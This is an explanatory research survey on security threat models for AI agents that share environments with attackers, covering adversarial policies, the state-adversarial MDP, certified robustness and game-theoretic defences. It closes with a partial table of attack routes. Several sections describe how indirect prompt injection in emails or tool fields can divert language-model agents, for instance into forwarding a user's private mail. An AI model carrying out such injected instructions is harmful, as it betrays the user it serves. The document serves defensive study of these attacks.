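# Treating the attacker as another agent: security analysis of AI systems that share an environment

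## Agents, shared environments and threat models

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly receives information about its surroundings and chooses what to do next. Self-driving cars, trading programs and assistants that manage a user's email are all agents, and they share their environments with other people and programs. Some of these may try to make the agent fail. Security researchers study what such an attacker could do and how to build agents that withstand it. Much of the early research on attacks against machine learning assumed an attacker who edits the system's input, for instance by changing a few pixels of an image.

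*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives two cases that this assumption fits badly. A pedestrian or another driver can change what a self-driving car's camera records by moving into view, but only in ways that physics allows. They cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish from the picture. On a financial exchange, a hostile trader can place orders that appear in the market data read by someone else's trading program, but cannot alter how a third party's orders appear in that data.

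The agent under attack is the *victim*. An *input attacker* alters the victim's observations directly, within a stated limit. A *co-present attacker*, such as the hostile driver or the hostile trader, takes part in the same environment as the victim and can affect the victim only through actions open to participants.

Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. The *state* is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, such as the position and speed of every vehicle on a road, including one hidden behind a lorry. An *observation* is what the agent receives, such as a camera image that doesn't show the hidden vehicle. The *action set* is everything the environment lets a participant do. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose actions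 based on what it has observed, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. A *reward* is a number that scores each step, and the agent aims for a high total.

A *threat model* states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks along these lines. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it misbehave, or extract private information from it. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on systems of several language-model agents, also requires a complete threat model to name the party and the property under protection and to state how long the attacker's influence persists. For the exchange, a usable threat model might describe a rival who wants the victim's program to buy at inflated prices, has watched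 its past trades, and can only place and cancel orders.

### From one decision-maker to several

The simplest formal model has one agent, which can observe the full state of its environment. A *Markov decision process* (MDP), written $(S, A, T, R)$, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on that state and action. An MDP can represent other agents, such as other drivers on a road, only as parts of the environment that behave according to fixed probabilities. In *SoK*, an earlier survey, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) reviewed 57 papers on attacks against learned policies and defences against those attacks, and found that researchers used the MDP more than any other framework,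 even though it does not include an adversary.

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) adds a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each one. There is still only one agent, but it now receives an observation instead of the state. In poker, for example, the state includes everyone's cards, but a player sees only their own hand and the cards on the table. Since a single observation may leave much of the state unknown, the policy has to use the whole history of observations and actions, or a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each state the agent might be in.

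A *stochastic game*, also called a Markov game, models several agents in a shared environment. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953. In each state, all agents choose actions at the same time, and their *joint action*, the full list of choices, determines the probabilities of the next state. Each agent has its own reward function, so the model can include an adversary, which is an agent whose actions affect the state and whose reward rises when the victim does badly. The game is *zero-sum* if one side's gain always equals the other's loss. There is no adversary if all agents share one reward function.

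Combining both additions gives the *partially observable stochastic game* (POSG), in which several agents act and each sees only its own observation. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, write it as the tuple

$$\langle I, S, \{b_0\}, \{A_i\}, \{O_i\}, P, \{R_i\} \rangle .$$

| Part | Meaning | On the exchange |
|---|---|---|
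| $I$ | The agents | The victim's program, the attacker and all other traders |
| $S$ | The possible states | Every open order, and each trader's cash and holdings |
| $b_0$ | The probabilities of the starting states | The situation when trading opens |
| $A_i$ | The actions open to agent $i$ | Placing or cancelling one's own orders, or waiting |
| $O_i$ | The observations agent $i$ can receive | The public data feed and one's own account |
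| $P$ | $P(s', \vec{o} \mid s, \vec{a})$, the probability that joint action $\vec{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and joint observation $\vec{o}$ | The rules for matching orders, and for what each trader gets to see |
| $R_i$ | The reward function of agent $i$ | Profit or loss |

In the POSG tuple, a co-present attacker can affect the victim's observation only through $P$. The attacker's choice is one element of $\vec{a}$, and the victim's observation is one element of $\vec{o}$. To represent an input attacker, an analyst has to add a function that changes observations after the environment has produced them, as Standen and colleagues do in one of their extensions of the POSG.

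A POSG with one agent is a POMDP. Adding agents makes the problem much harder, because agents that see different things hold no common belief about the state, and each must also consider what the others plan to do. The number of possible plans also grows very fast with the number of steps. With two actions and two possible observations, a four-step plan has to cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 situations, so each agent has $2^{15}$ = 32,768 possible plans. For five steps, each has more than two billion. On a problem with this few actions and observations, Bernstein and colleagues found that a program that listed every plan completed three steps before it ran out of memory on a machine with two gigabytes. They reached four steps by discarding plans that an agent could do without. A security problem can be stated precisely as a POSG, but one of realistic size can seldom be solved exactly.

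### What the attacker knows, and who moves first

A *white-box* attacker knows the system fully, including its training data and internal design. A *black-box* attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and see the results. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for the range in between. White-box access is a strong assumption that analysts make mainly to test a system against the worst case. What an attacker knows is separate from what the attacker can change. Someone standing on the pavement with a stolen copy of a car's software is a white-box attacker but cannot edit the car's camera image.

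Gleave and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who can watch any number of the victim's actions. They also assume that the victim's policy stays fixed. Developers of safety-critical systems commonly test a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

Freezing the victim simplifies the attacker's problem. The victim's reactions become one more regularity of the environment, and the two-player game turns into an MDP with a single decision-maker. With $\alpha$ for the attacker and $v$ for the victim, the attacker faces the transition function

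$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s),$$

where $\pi_v$ is the victim's policy. The attacker can then look for a good policy with ordinary reinforcement learning. The strategy that does best against a given fixed strategy of the others is the *best response* to it.

*Exploitability* is how much an opponent playing a best response can gain against a policy. For two-player zero-sum games, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of perfect play:

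$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi)).$$

Here $v^*$ is the player's expected payoff when both sides play optimally, and $v(\pi, b(\pi))$ is the player's expected payoff when the opponent uses the best response $b(\pi)$. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, $v^* = 0$. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses on average to an opponent who always plays paper. That opponent wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the policy's exploitability is 0.25 points per round. An even mix of the three moves has an exploitability of zero.

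Exploitability is a rather blunt measure of security. A strong chess player with one losing line of play and a player who always resigns are equally exploitable, since a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also considering how much training an attacker needs to find the weakness. Nobody can compute an exact best response in large games such as Go, which has roughly $10^{170}$ decision points, so researchers train an approximate one and obtain a lower bound on exploitability. The victim is at least as exploitable as the attacker's results show, but a failed attack doesn't establish that the victim is secure, because the attacker may have searched badly.

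Driving is largely cooperative rather than zero-sum, and Gleave and colleagues point out that even the optimal policy may be exploitable in such settings. A car that brakes for every pedestrian will also brake for one who steps out just to stop it, but few people would want a car without that weakness.

The order of play also matters. In a *Stackelberg game*, one side (the leader) commits to a strategy first, and the other (the follower) observes it and responds. A developer who releases a frozen model is the leader, because attackers can study the model before they act. Kouam and Rass (2026) analyse computer network defence this way in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*. Their defender places a limited number of intrusion detectors. The attacker, already somewhere inside the network, learns where the detectors are and plans a route to the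 target by solving an MDP. Kouam and Rass treat this as the worst case for the defender and compare it with cases where the attacker has partial or no information about the detectors.

Moving first does not always put a player at a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock loses every round, but one who commits to choosing each move with equal probability is no worse off, provided the opponent learns only the probabilities and not the next move. The same holds for optimal random strategies in two-player zero-sum games generally. The defender in Kouam and Rass's model is worse off for being observed because it chooses one definite placement. Kouam and Rass justify this restriction by noting that network administrators need clear instructions and that randomised defences are often hard to implement.

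### Language-model agents in the same terms

A language model is a neural network that produces text in response to text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in software that prompts the model, runs the function calls in its output, and adds the results to the next prompt. The functions available to the model, such as a web search or a command that sends email, are called *tools*.

The formal models apply to language-model agents with little change. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, models such an agent as a POMDP. An action is a tool name with its arguments. Observations consist of the user's prompt, the tool descriptions and the output of earlier tool calls, and the policy is the language model itself, which takes the accumulated history as its prompt. *ProgAgent* (2026) uses a similar model, in which databases, files and tools make up the state of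 the environment, and natural-language replies count as actions alongside tool calls. For several agents, *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a POSG to model language-model agents that must predict their opponents' moves. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) places attackers and defenders together in a partially observable Markov game, which is another name for a POSG.

An assistant that manages a mailbox observes web pages, incoming emails and tool results, and acts by sending messages and calling tools. An outsider also acts when they email the user, exactly as any correspondent would. The email becomes part of the environment's state, and the assistant observes it when it next reads the inbox.

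Such a message can carry an *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in content that a language-model agent will read, to divert the agent from its user's task. The attack is possible because language models take in instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in an email can work as a command. Vassilev and colleagues describe injected text that makes an assistant forward private emails to the attacker or send similar malicious messages to everyone in the user's contact list. Unlike direct prompt injection, where the hostile text comes from the user, the indirect form comes from a third party, and the user is often the victim.

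The distinction between a co-present attacker and an input attacker is less sharp for text than for driving. Physics limits how a driver's movements can change the pixels of a camera image, but an assistant may read an email exactly as the attacker wrote it. A co-present attacker then controls that part of the observation almost as fully as an input attacker would. As in the stock exchange case, the attacker still cannot alter what others send, such as a message from the user's bank.

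Researchers view the attacker in four ways, and so can describe the same hostile email quite differently. Some treat the attack as interference with inputs, so the email alters the victim's observations and the defender wants behaviour that stays sound under every alteration within a stated limit. Others treat the attacker as another agent with its own policy and reward, and the email as its move in a partially observable stochastic game (POSG). A third group, including Yang and colleagues, views the system as a network of agents and traces how hostile influence spreads through messages, shared memory and delegated authority among agents that may each be safe alone. Engineers who favour confinement assume that some attack will succeed, whoever is behind it, and restrict what the agent can do.

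## The attacker as interference with the victim's inputs

A car that misjudges its position by a metre may hit a wall, whether the error comes from a weak satellite signal, a roadside jammer or someone who has broken into the car's network. Researchers who model attacks as interference with inputs generalise from cases like this. If an agent behaves well under every change to its observations within some limit, its developers don't need to know who might make such a change, how or why, so the same test covers intruders, hostile participants and ordinary sensor noise.

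Such tampering is also a realistic threat. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) argue in *CAMP in the Odyssey* that attackers generally find it easier to falsify a robot's sensor data than to control its actions or alter its parameters while it runs. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) describe two familiar forms in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker reads transmitted data before changing it. In sensor spoofing, the attacker feeds false signals to a GPS receiver or laser rangefinder without seeing the true readings.

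A stated limit also allows proofs that cover every change within it, including changes nobody has thought of yet. Testing an agent against known attacks shows only how it handles those attacks.

### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this view its standard formal model, the *state-adversarial MDP*. They add two things to an ordinary MDP: a function $\nu$, which replaces the state that the victim observes, and a set $B(s)$ of permitted replacements for each state $s$. The victim acts on the false state, but the environment moves on from the true one:

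$$a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s)), \qquad s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s, a), \qquad \nu(s) \in B(s).$$

An attacker who falsifies a car's GPS reading makes the car steer as if it were somewhere else, without changing its actual position. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) cannot represent an attacker who picks the most harmful reading, because observations in a POMDP follow fixed probabilities.

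An attacker who could substitute any state could blind the victim completely, which would make the problem trivial, so researchers usually limit the size of the change. If an observation is a list of numbers and $\delta$ is what the attacker adds to it, a *norm bound* requires $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. With $p = \infty$, the limit applies to each number separately. In an image with pixel values from 0 to 255, $\epsilon = 8$ lets the attacker change every value by up to 8, which a person would barely notice. With $p = 2$, the limit applies to the overall length of $\delta$, so the attacker can change one number a lot or many numbers a little. Wang and colleagues set a single limit for a whole episode, so their attacker can concentrate its changes on the moments that matter most.

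As with a co-present attacker, fixing the victim's policy turns the attacker's problem into an MDP, but the attacker's action is now the false state it shows the victim. For the victim, the problem is a state-adversarial MDP. An ordinary finite MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, but in a state-adversarial MDP a random policy may beat every deterministic one, and there may be no policy based only on the current observation that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which false reports make the normally optimal policy choose the wrong action everywhere and earn nothing, while a policy that picks actions at random still earns some reward.

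They also prove a limit on the damage. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ without an attack, and $\tilde V_\pi(s)$ the same under the worst permitted attack. Then

$$\max_s \left[ V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s) \right] \le \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \tfrac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}.$$

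$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the policy gives any set of actions in the two states. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much a reward counts relative to one a step earlier. An agent that acts much the same in neighbouring states therefore cannot lose much reward. Zhang and colleagues trained agents with several algorithms, adding a penalty for acting differently in neighbouring states. These agents withstood strong attacks much better, and in several environments they also did better when nobody attacked.

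The inequality is a weak guarantee, though. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$, while no attack can reduce the agent's return by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if false states shift the action probabilities by less than about one percentage point.

Neural networks often react erratically to small changes in their input, but agents without neural networks can also be vulnerable to such changes. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed an optimal policy for a small grid with a target and some traps, without using a neural network. The policy was optimal only for an agent with accurate observations, and an attacker who could misreport the agent's position by a single cell made it run into a trap repeatedly.

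### Guarantees from added noise

The most widely used way to prove a stronger guarantee is *policy smoothing*, which Wang and colleagues build on. The defender adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation, runs the agent many times, and records the total reward of each run. From these runs the defender computes a lower confidence bound $P$ on the probability of reaching some reward threshold. If an attacker then adds changes with a combined length of at most $\tau$ over the episode, the probability of reaching the threshold is still at least

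$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(P) - \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The noise partly drowns out the attacker's changes, and the formula holds whatever those changes are.

Suppose $P$ is 95%. The guarantee is 74% for $\tau = \sigma$, 36% for $\tau = 2\sigma$, and 9% for $\tau = 3\sigma$. More noise would extend the guarantee to larger changes, but the agent would have to act on worse observations. Wang and colleagues report that the guaranteed reward drops rapidly to zero as the permitted change grows. Their training method widens the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions, so noise is less likely to reverse their order. It achieves up to twice the guaranteed reward of earlier methods.

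Training for caution helps up to a point. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, trained agents to seek outcomes that were consistent as well as good on average. As risk aversion increased, guaranteed performance rose at first, then fell because the policies became too conservative. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker alters only the first observation of an episode, to keep the calculation tractable.

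### Optimal attack and optimal defence

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can intercept everything that passes between the victim and the environment. This attacker can change the state itself, the victim's observation, the victim's action or the reward. Each is limited to a set of permitted changes, which represents what is physically possible or unlikely to arouse suspicion. The attacker may want to minimise the victim's reward or make the victim follow a policy the attacker chooses.

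To find the best attack on a fixed victim, McMahan and colleagues divide each time step into four moments, one for each thing the attacker can change. At each moment, the attacker knows what has happened so far in the step and decides what value to pass on. For example, when the environment is in state $s$ and produces observation $o$, the attacker passes on $o^\dagger$ instead, and the victim draws an action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid o^\dagger)$. The attacker then faces the situation $(s, o^\dagger, a)$ and may replace the action too. This process is another MDP, which they call a meta-MDP, and its transition probabilities include the victim's policy.

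The meta-MDP isn't much larger than the original problem. Its size grows roughly with the product of the numbers of states, observations, actions and possible rewards. Standard planning methods therefore find an optimal attack in polynomial time, meaning the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An attacker who doesn't know the environment or the victim's policy can learn an optimal attack from a polynomial number of interactions.

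Defence is harder. A developer could train the victim against a known attack, but McMahan and colleagues point out that an attacker might lie about its method to lure the victim into a policy that suits the attacker, and other attackers will use other methods. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game with the victim as leader. The victim looks for

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \in BR(\pi)} V_1^{\pi,\nu},$$

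where $BR(\pi)$ is the set of the attacker's best responses and $V_1^{\pi,\nu}$ is the victim's expected reward. Finding such a policy is NP-hard, even approximately, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. The difficulty comes from false observations. A victim that cannot trust what it sees has to solve a POMDP even against a single known attack.

If the victim sees the full state and the attacker cannot falsify that view, a polynomial-time defence exists in two cases: when the attacker only wants to minimise the victim's reward, and when the task has a fixed number of steps, whatever the attacker wants. Both results also require either a finite set of possible rewards or an attacker who cannot tamper with rewards. For a fixed number of steps, the method starts at the last step. It works out the attacker's best reply to each action the victim could take, picks the action with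 the best result for the victim, and moves back a step. These cases allow tampering with states, actions and rewards, but exclude the false observations that the state-adversarial MDP was designed to represent.

McMahan and colleagues illustrate the theory on a ten-by-ten grid with lava in some cells. The victim has 20 steps to cross from one corner to the opposite one, earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 for each entry into lava. Its best route scores 3. The attacker can act only in two unmonitored regions near the edges. False observations there reduce the score to −100, and altered actions reduce it to −160. Changes to the victim's true position reduce it only to 0, since the victim can walk straight out of the lava. The defended policy scores 3 again by taking a path between the two regions, where the attacker can't act. McMahan and colleagues concede that even an optimal defence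 may not help much if the attacker is too powerful.

### Experiments on current agents

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) describes an attack on teams of agents trained to complete a task without exceeding a safety limit. The attacker knows the agents' policies and can alter what some of them observe. It first looks for the actions by those agents that would do the most harm even if the others tried to compensate, and then for small changes to their observations that would induce those actions.

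In a simulated robot-hand task with six agents, an attack that altered the observations of three agents raised the safety cost of one widely used algorithm from 0 to 21.4. The task reward was 626.6, slightly above the 618.7 without an attack, so an operator watching only the reward would not have noticed the attack. Random noise within the same limit left the safety cost at 0, so a test with noise alone would have missed the weakness.

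A weak attack can mislead evaluators in the same way. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that plan with a *world model*, a learned simulation of how their environment will respond. The attacker could change only the images the agents received, by a limited amount per pixel. An automated search chose the type of attack and its settings, starting with those that had worked on similar tasks. On 26 Atari games, the attacks it found reduced the reward of the agent DreamerV3 by an average of 1.034 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.446 for random search and 0.497 for another automated method. On 20 simulated control tasks, the reduction was 0.682, compared with 0.352 for random search. The new search also took longer, 106 minutes instead of 73 on the Atari games, so some of its advantage may come from extra computing time. Still, an evaluator who used random search would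 have seen only about half the damage.

Messages between agents are also inputs that an attacker can alter. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, altered a few of the messages that a single agent received, again with a norm bound on the changes and full knowledge of the victim. Their attack estimates how much a small change to each message would affect the victim's choice, and uses the estimates to decide which agent to target, which messages to alter and when. It was the most effective attack in half of 30 scenarios, and in those it improved on existing attacks by 42% on average.

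Some of the systems did better under attack than without it. Standen and colleagues suspect that the agents were less well trained than the attack assumes. The attack pushes an agent towards the action it rates worst, which does harm only if the agent's ratings are right.

### Language-model agents

Researchers who study language-model agents often make a simpler form of the same assumption. In *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls one external source that the agent will read, such as the body of an email, and replaces its content with a text $p$. The agent's observation at that step is then $o_t = p$. The attacker cannot see the user's instruction or the model's internals, and tries to maximise the probability that the agent carries out a chosen action at some point in the task. Anyone who can email the user controls the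 body of that email, so the assumption is easier to defend here than for camera pixels.

The attacker is now limited in where they can write, but not in how much they can change the text. The guarantees above depend on limiting the size of the change, but a limit on the number of altered characters would make little sense here, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction. Nor can a developer require the agent to act the same whatever the field contains, because an assistant that summarises emails has to respond to what they say. A workable requirement has to name forbidden outcomes, such as an email causing the assistant to forward private messages. Defences that track where each piece of text came from are meant to enforce requirements of this kind.

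### Does the worst case err on the safe side?

The usual objection to these models is that the attackers they describe don't exist. In Gleave and colleagues' example, a hostile driver cannot add noise to chosen pixels. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who intercepts sensor data and knows every agent's policy. Andam and colleagues state that they study how to craft harmful changes and leave aside how an attacker would gain the ability to make them.

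Defenders of the approach can reply that a worst-case analysis errs on the safe side. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2021 that the victim's reward under an optimal attack is a lower bound on the reward it can receive. Granting the attacker impossible powers can only lower this bound, so an agent that is safe against the imaginary attacker is also safe against any weaker, real one, though it will be somewhat more cautious than necessary.

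This is a good answer as long as everything a real attacker can do falls within the limit. But the limit is often a number that the analyst picked. In one of Andam and colleagues' food-gathering games, the attack lengthened episodes by 6% at the smallest limit they tried and by 285% at the largest, and nothing in the model determines which limit a real attacker would respect. A driver who cuts in front of a car changes much of that car's camera image within a second, far more than any barely visible change to the pixels. Raising the limit to include such changes doesn't help, because the permitted images would then include both an empty road and a blocked one, and a car should not act the same on both.

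The driver also changes the true state, which the attacker in a state-adversarial MDP cannot do. The car's camera may report the new situation accurately, and robustness to false observations then offers no protection. An adversarial policy can do harm through true observations alone. McMahan and colleagues do include attacks on the state, but their attacker picks the new state from a permitted set, whereas a hostile driver has to bring it about by driving.

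## The attacker as another agent in the environment

Gleave and colleagues limit the attacker to ordinary actions by making it a player in a two-player stochastic game:

$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_v), T, (R_\alpha, R_v)).$$

The players share the states $S$ and the transition function $T$, but each has its own action set and reward function, marked $\alpha$ for the attacker and $v$ for the victim.

### From a two-player game to a one-player problem

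Once the developer has frozen the victim's policy $\pi_v$, only the attacker still has choices to make, and the game becomes a Markov decision process (MDP). Averaging over the victim's possible actions gives its transition probabilities:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_v).$$

If a car's software brakes 90% of the time when someone cuts in, a hostile driver can treat that figure like the chance of skidding on ice. The victim's policy enters the reward in the same way:

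$$R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_v, s'), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s).$$

In the resulting MDP, $M_\alpha = (S, A_\alpha, T_\alpha, R'_\alpha)$, the attacker looks for a policy that maximises its expected discounted reward:

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R'_\alpha\big(s^{(t)}, a_\alpha^{(t)}, s^{(t+1)}\big)\right].$$

An attacker who knows all the rules of the game still doesn't know $T_\alpha$, because it depends on the victim's policy, which is a black box. The attacker can't calculate a plan in advance, but can use ordinary reinforcement learning to play against the victim many times and keep what works. Gleave and colleagues used a standard algorithm and gave the attacker a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training an attack on one of their simulated robots took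 about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker doesn't need to understand why the victim fails, and better general-purpose learning algorithms also make better attack tools.

The derivation assumes that the victim reacts only to the current state, but several of the robots had a memory, and a language-model agent reacts to everything in its prompt. For these victims, $s$ must include the victim's memory, which the attacker usually cannot see, so the attacker faces a partially observable problem instead of an MDP. If the victim keeps learning during the attack, $T_\alpha$ also changes over time, and an attack that worked earlier may stop working.

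The attacker also needs a reward to learn from. In a zero-sum game it can use the opposite of the victim's reward, but a stranger on a motorway has no access to the reward used by another company's car. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers in this position. They are bystanders who take no part in the victims' task and affect them only through the shared environment, while every other agent's policy stays fixed. Peng and colleagues rewarded the bystanders when the victims were damaged or their task was delayed, since both are visible signs of failure. Because a bystander sees only part of the state, they also trained a neural network with a memory to estimate the reward at each step from partial observations.

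In a motorway simulation, the attack reduced the victims' success rate by 90% with this estimated reward and by 25% with a conventional one. On one map of the strategy game StarCraft II, the corresponding reductions were 80% and 20%, but on another map both were 90%. An attacker can sometimes succeed without access to the victim's reward or the full state, but a poorly chosen substitute reward may make the victim look less vulnerable than it is.

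### What "the same action set" means

An attacker that shares the environment can take the actions available to any participant in its role. When two identical robots wrestle, the action sets $A_\alpha$ and $A_v$ are the same. In a penalty shootout, the two robots may have the same body, but the goalkeeper has to stay near the goal. On a computer network, the sets have little in common because a defender reconfigures the network while an intruder runs programs on machines it has compromised.

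Researchers who study language-model agents differ on what the attacker can do. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that attacker and victim share the same interfaces and tools. The attacker can change emails, documents and database records, but not the user's request, the system's instructions, the tools' code or the model itself. This assumption is reasonable for a malicious colleague or a second agent with equal access. It gives too much power to an outsider, who can send an email but usually cannot edit a company's database.

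An attacker can also be an agent without being co-present in this sense. In the "environment-as-adversary" setting of *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026), the adversary controls what the agent observes, including web pages and emails, so it is an input attacker despite the name. *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks for Multiple Agent Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) models several attackers, each with its own budget and a cost for attacking each victim. In one version, the cost rises with the cube of the distance between attacker and victim. These attackers have locations in the environment, but they spend their budgets on making victims believe they are somewhere they are not. A reader has to check what the attacker's actions change to tell which model a study uses.

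### Reachability and the seller board

A small example shows how the two kinds of attacker differ. A buying agent watches a board with three slots, one for each seller. Each slot shows "post" if its seller has posted an offer and "no post" otherwise, so the buyer can receive 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different observations.

An input attacker with no limit can show the buyer any of the 8. An attacker who holds one seller's slot can produce only 2 from any given state, because the other slots show what the other sellers have done. If seller 2 has posted and seller 3 hasn't, an attacker in slot 1 can choose between (post, post, no post) and (no post, post, no post). The set of observations open to the attacker is

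$$\mathrm{Reach}(s) = \{\, o(s, a_\alpha) : a_\alpha \in A_\alpha \,\},$$

where $o(s, a_\alpha)$ is the board that results from action $a_\alpha$ when the other slots stay as they are in $s$. In an environment with chance events, each action leads to a probability distribution over observations, and the attacker chooses among those distributions.

This model limits an attack to what the attacker can bring about, whereas a norm bound limits the size of the change. Neither limit is always stricter than the other. An input attacker who may alter at most one slot can reach 4 boards, including two that misreport what another seller has done. The attacker in slot 1 cannot misreport another seller's action. But if the slots showed prices, the attacker in slot 1 could post an absurdly high or low price, which a tight norm bound would rule out.

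How much power the attacker gains depends on the victim's policy. Suppose the buyer buys only when at least two sellers have posted. An unrestricted input attacker can always cause or prevent a purchase. The attacker in slot 1 decides the outcome only when exactly one of the other two sellers has posted, which happens half the time if each posts independently with probability 1/2.

The attacker's reach can grow over several steps. Suppose seller 2 copies whatever seller 1 did on the previous step. The attacker can then set slot 1 directly and slot 2 one step later, so it can reach 4 of the 8 boards and trigger a purchase without anyone else's help. Counting only the immediate effects of an action therefore underestimates such an attacker. The number of boards it can reach also depends on rules outside the model, such as whether one person can register as several sellers. An attacker with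 $k$ of $n$ slots reaches $2^k$ of the $2^n$ boards, so allowing multiple registrations removes much of the protection.

Mou and colleagues use an automated search to test reachability for language-model agents. They define an *attack point* as a free-text field in the environment together with the tool operations that can write it and those that can read it. Their program first discards fields that cannot hold instructions, such as dates and identification numbers. A language model then reads the tools' source code to find which operations write and read each remaining field, and only fields with both kinds of operation count as attack points. Finally, the program runs the victim on harmless tasks and keeps the attack points that the victim reads along the way.

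Mou and colleagues started with 191 simulated environments, all written by language models, and kept the 88 (46%) in which a user's task led the agent past an attack point. The share may be quite different in real software, and a new task can lead an agent to read a field it had never opened before.

### Attacks that break no rules of the environment

An input attacker may show the victim something impossible, such as a car that jumps 50 metres in a tenth of a second. A victim with an accurate model of its environment can notice the inconsistency. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) point out that this check fails against an attacker acting in the same environment, since the rules in $T$ stay the same and only the other agent's behaviour changes. In their air traffic control example, falsifying a radar reading would require access to the sensor or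 the communication system, but an attacker could take over a commercial drone and fly it so that it interferes with the radar.

The attacker might not control the drone completely. Liu and colleagues assume that at each step it acts on the attacker's policy $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise follows its normal policy $\hat\pi_\alpha$:

$$\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s) = (1 - \epsilon)\,\hat\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s) + \epsilon\,\tilde\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s).$$

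With $\epsilon = 1$ this is Gleave and colleagues' model, and with $\epsilon = 0$ there is no attack. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the victim loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Like Zhang and colleagues' bound for false observations, this bound is of little use for long tasks. For $\gamma = 0.99$ it is $20{,}000\,\epsilon$, but the victim's total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the attacker has control less than 0.5% of the time.

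The victim can still look for statistical signs of an attack by estimating how often each of its actions leads to each next state, since these frequencies depend on what the other agent does. Liu and colleagues prove that the change in these frequencies never exceeds the change in the other agent's policy. An attacker with a small $\epsilon$ is therefore hard to detect, but it can also do only limited harm. In their simulated wrestling matches, however, attackers won as often as earlier ones while behaving much less conspicuously.

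### Five routes to a victim

Standen and colleagues survey attacks on learned policies. They distinguish five ways an attacker can affect an agent and examine which of eight existing formal models can represent each one.

| Route | What the attacker does | Existing models that can represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Action perturbation | Changes the action that the victim has chosen | Two action-robust versions of the MDP |
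| Observation perturbation | Changes what the victim observes | State-adversarial MDP |
| Communication perturbation | Intercepts and changes messages between agents | None |
| Malicious communications | Sends the victim new messages | Stochastic game, POSG |
| Natural adversarial examples | Acts so that the environment reaches a state the victim handles badly | Stochastic game, POSG |

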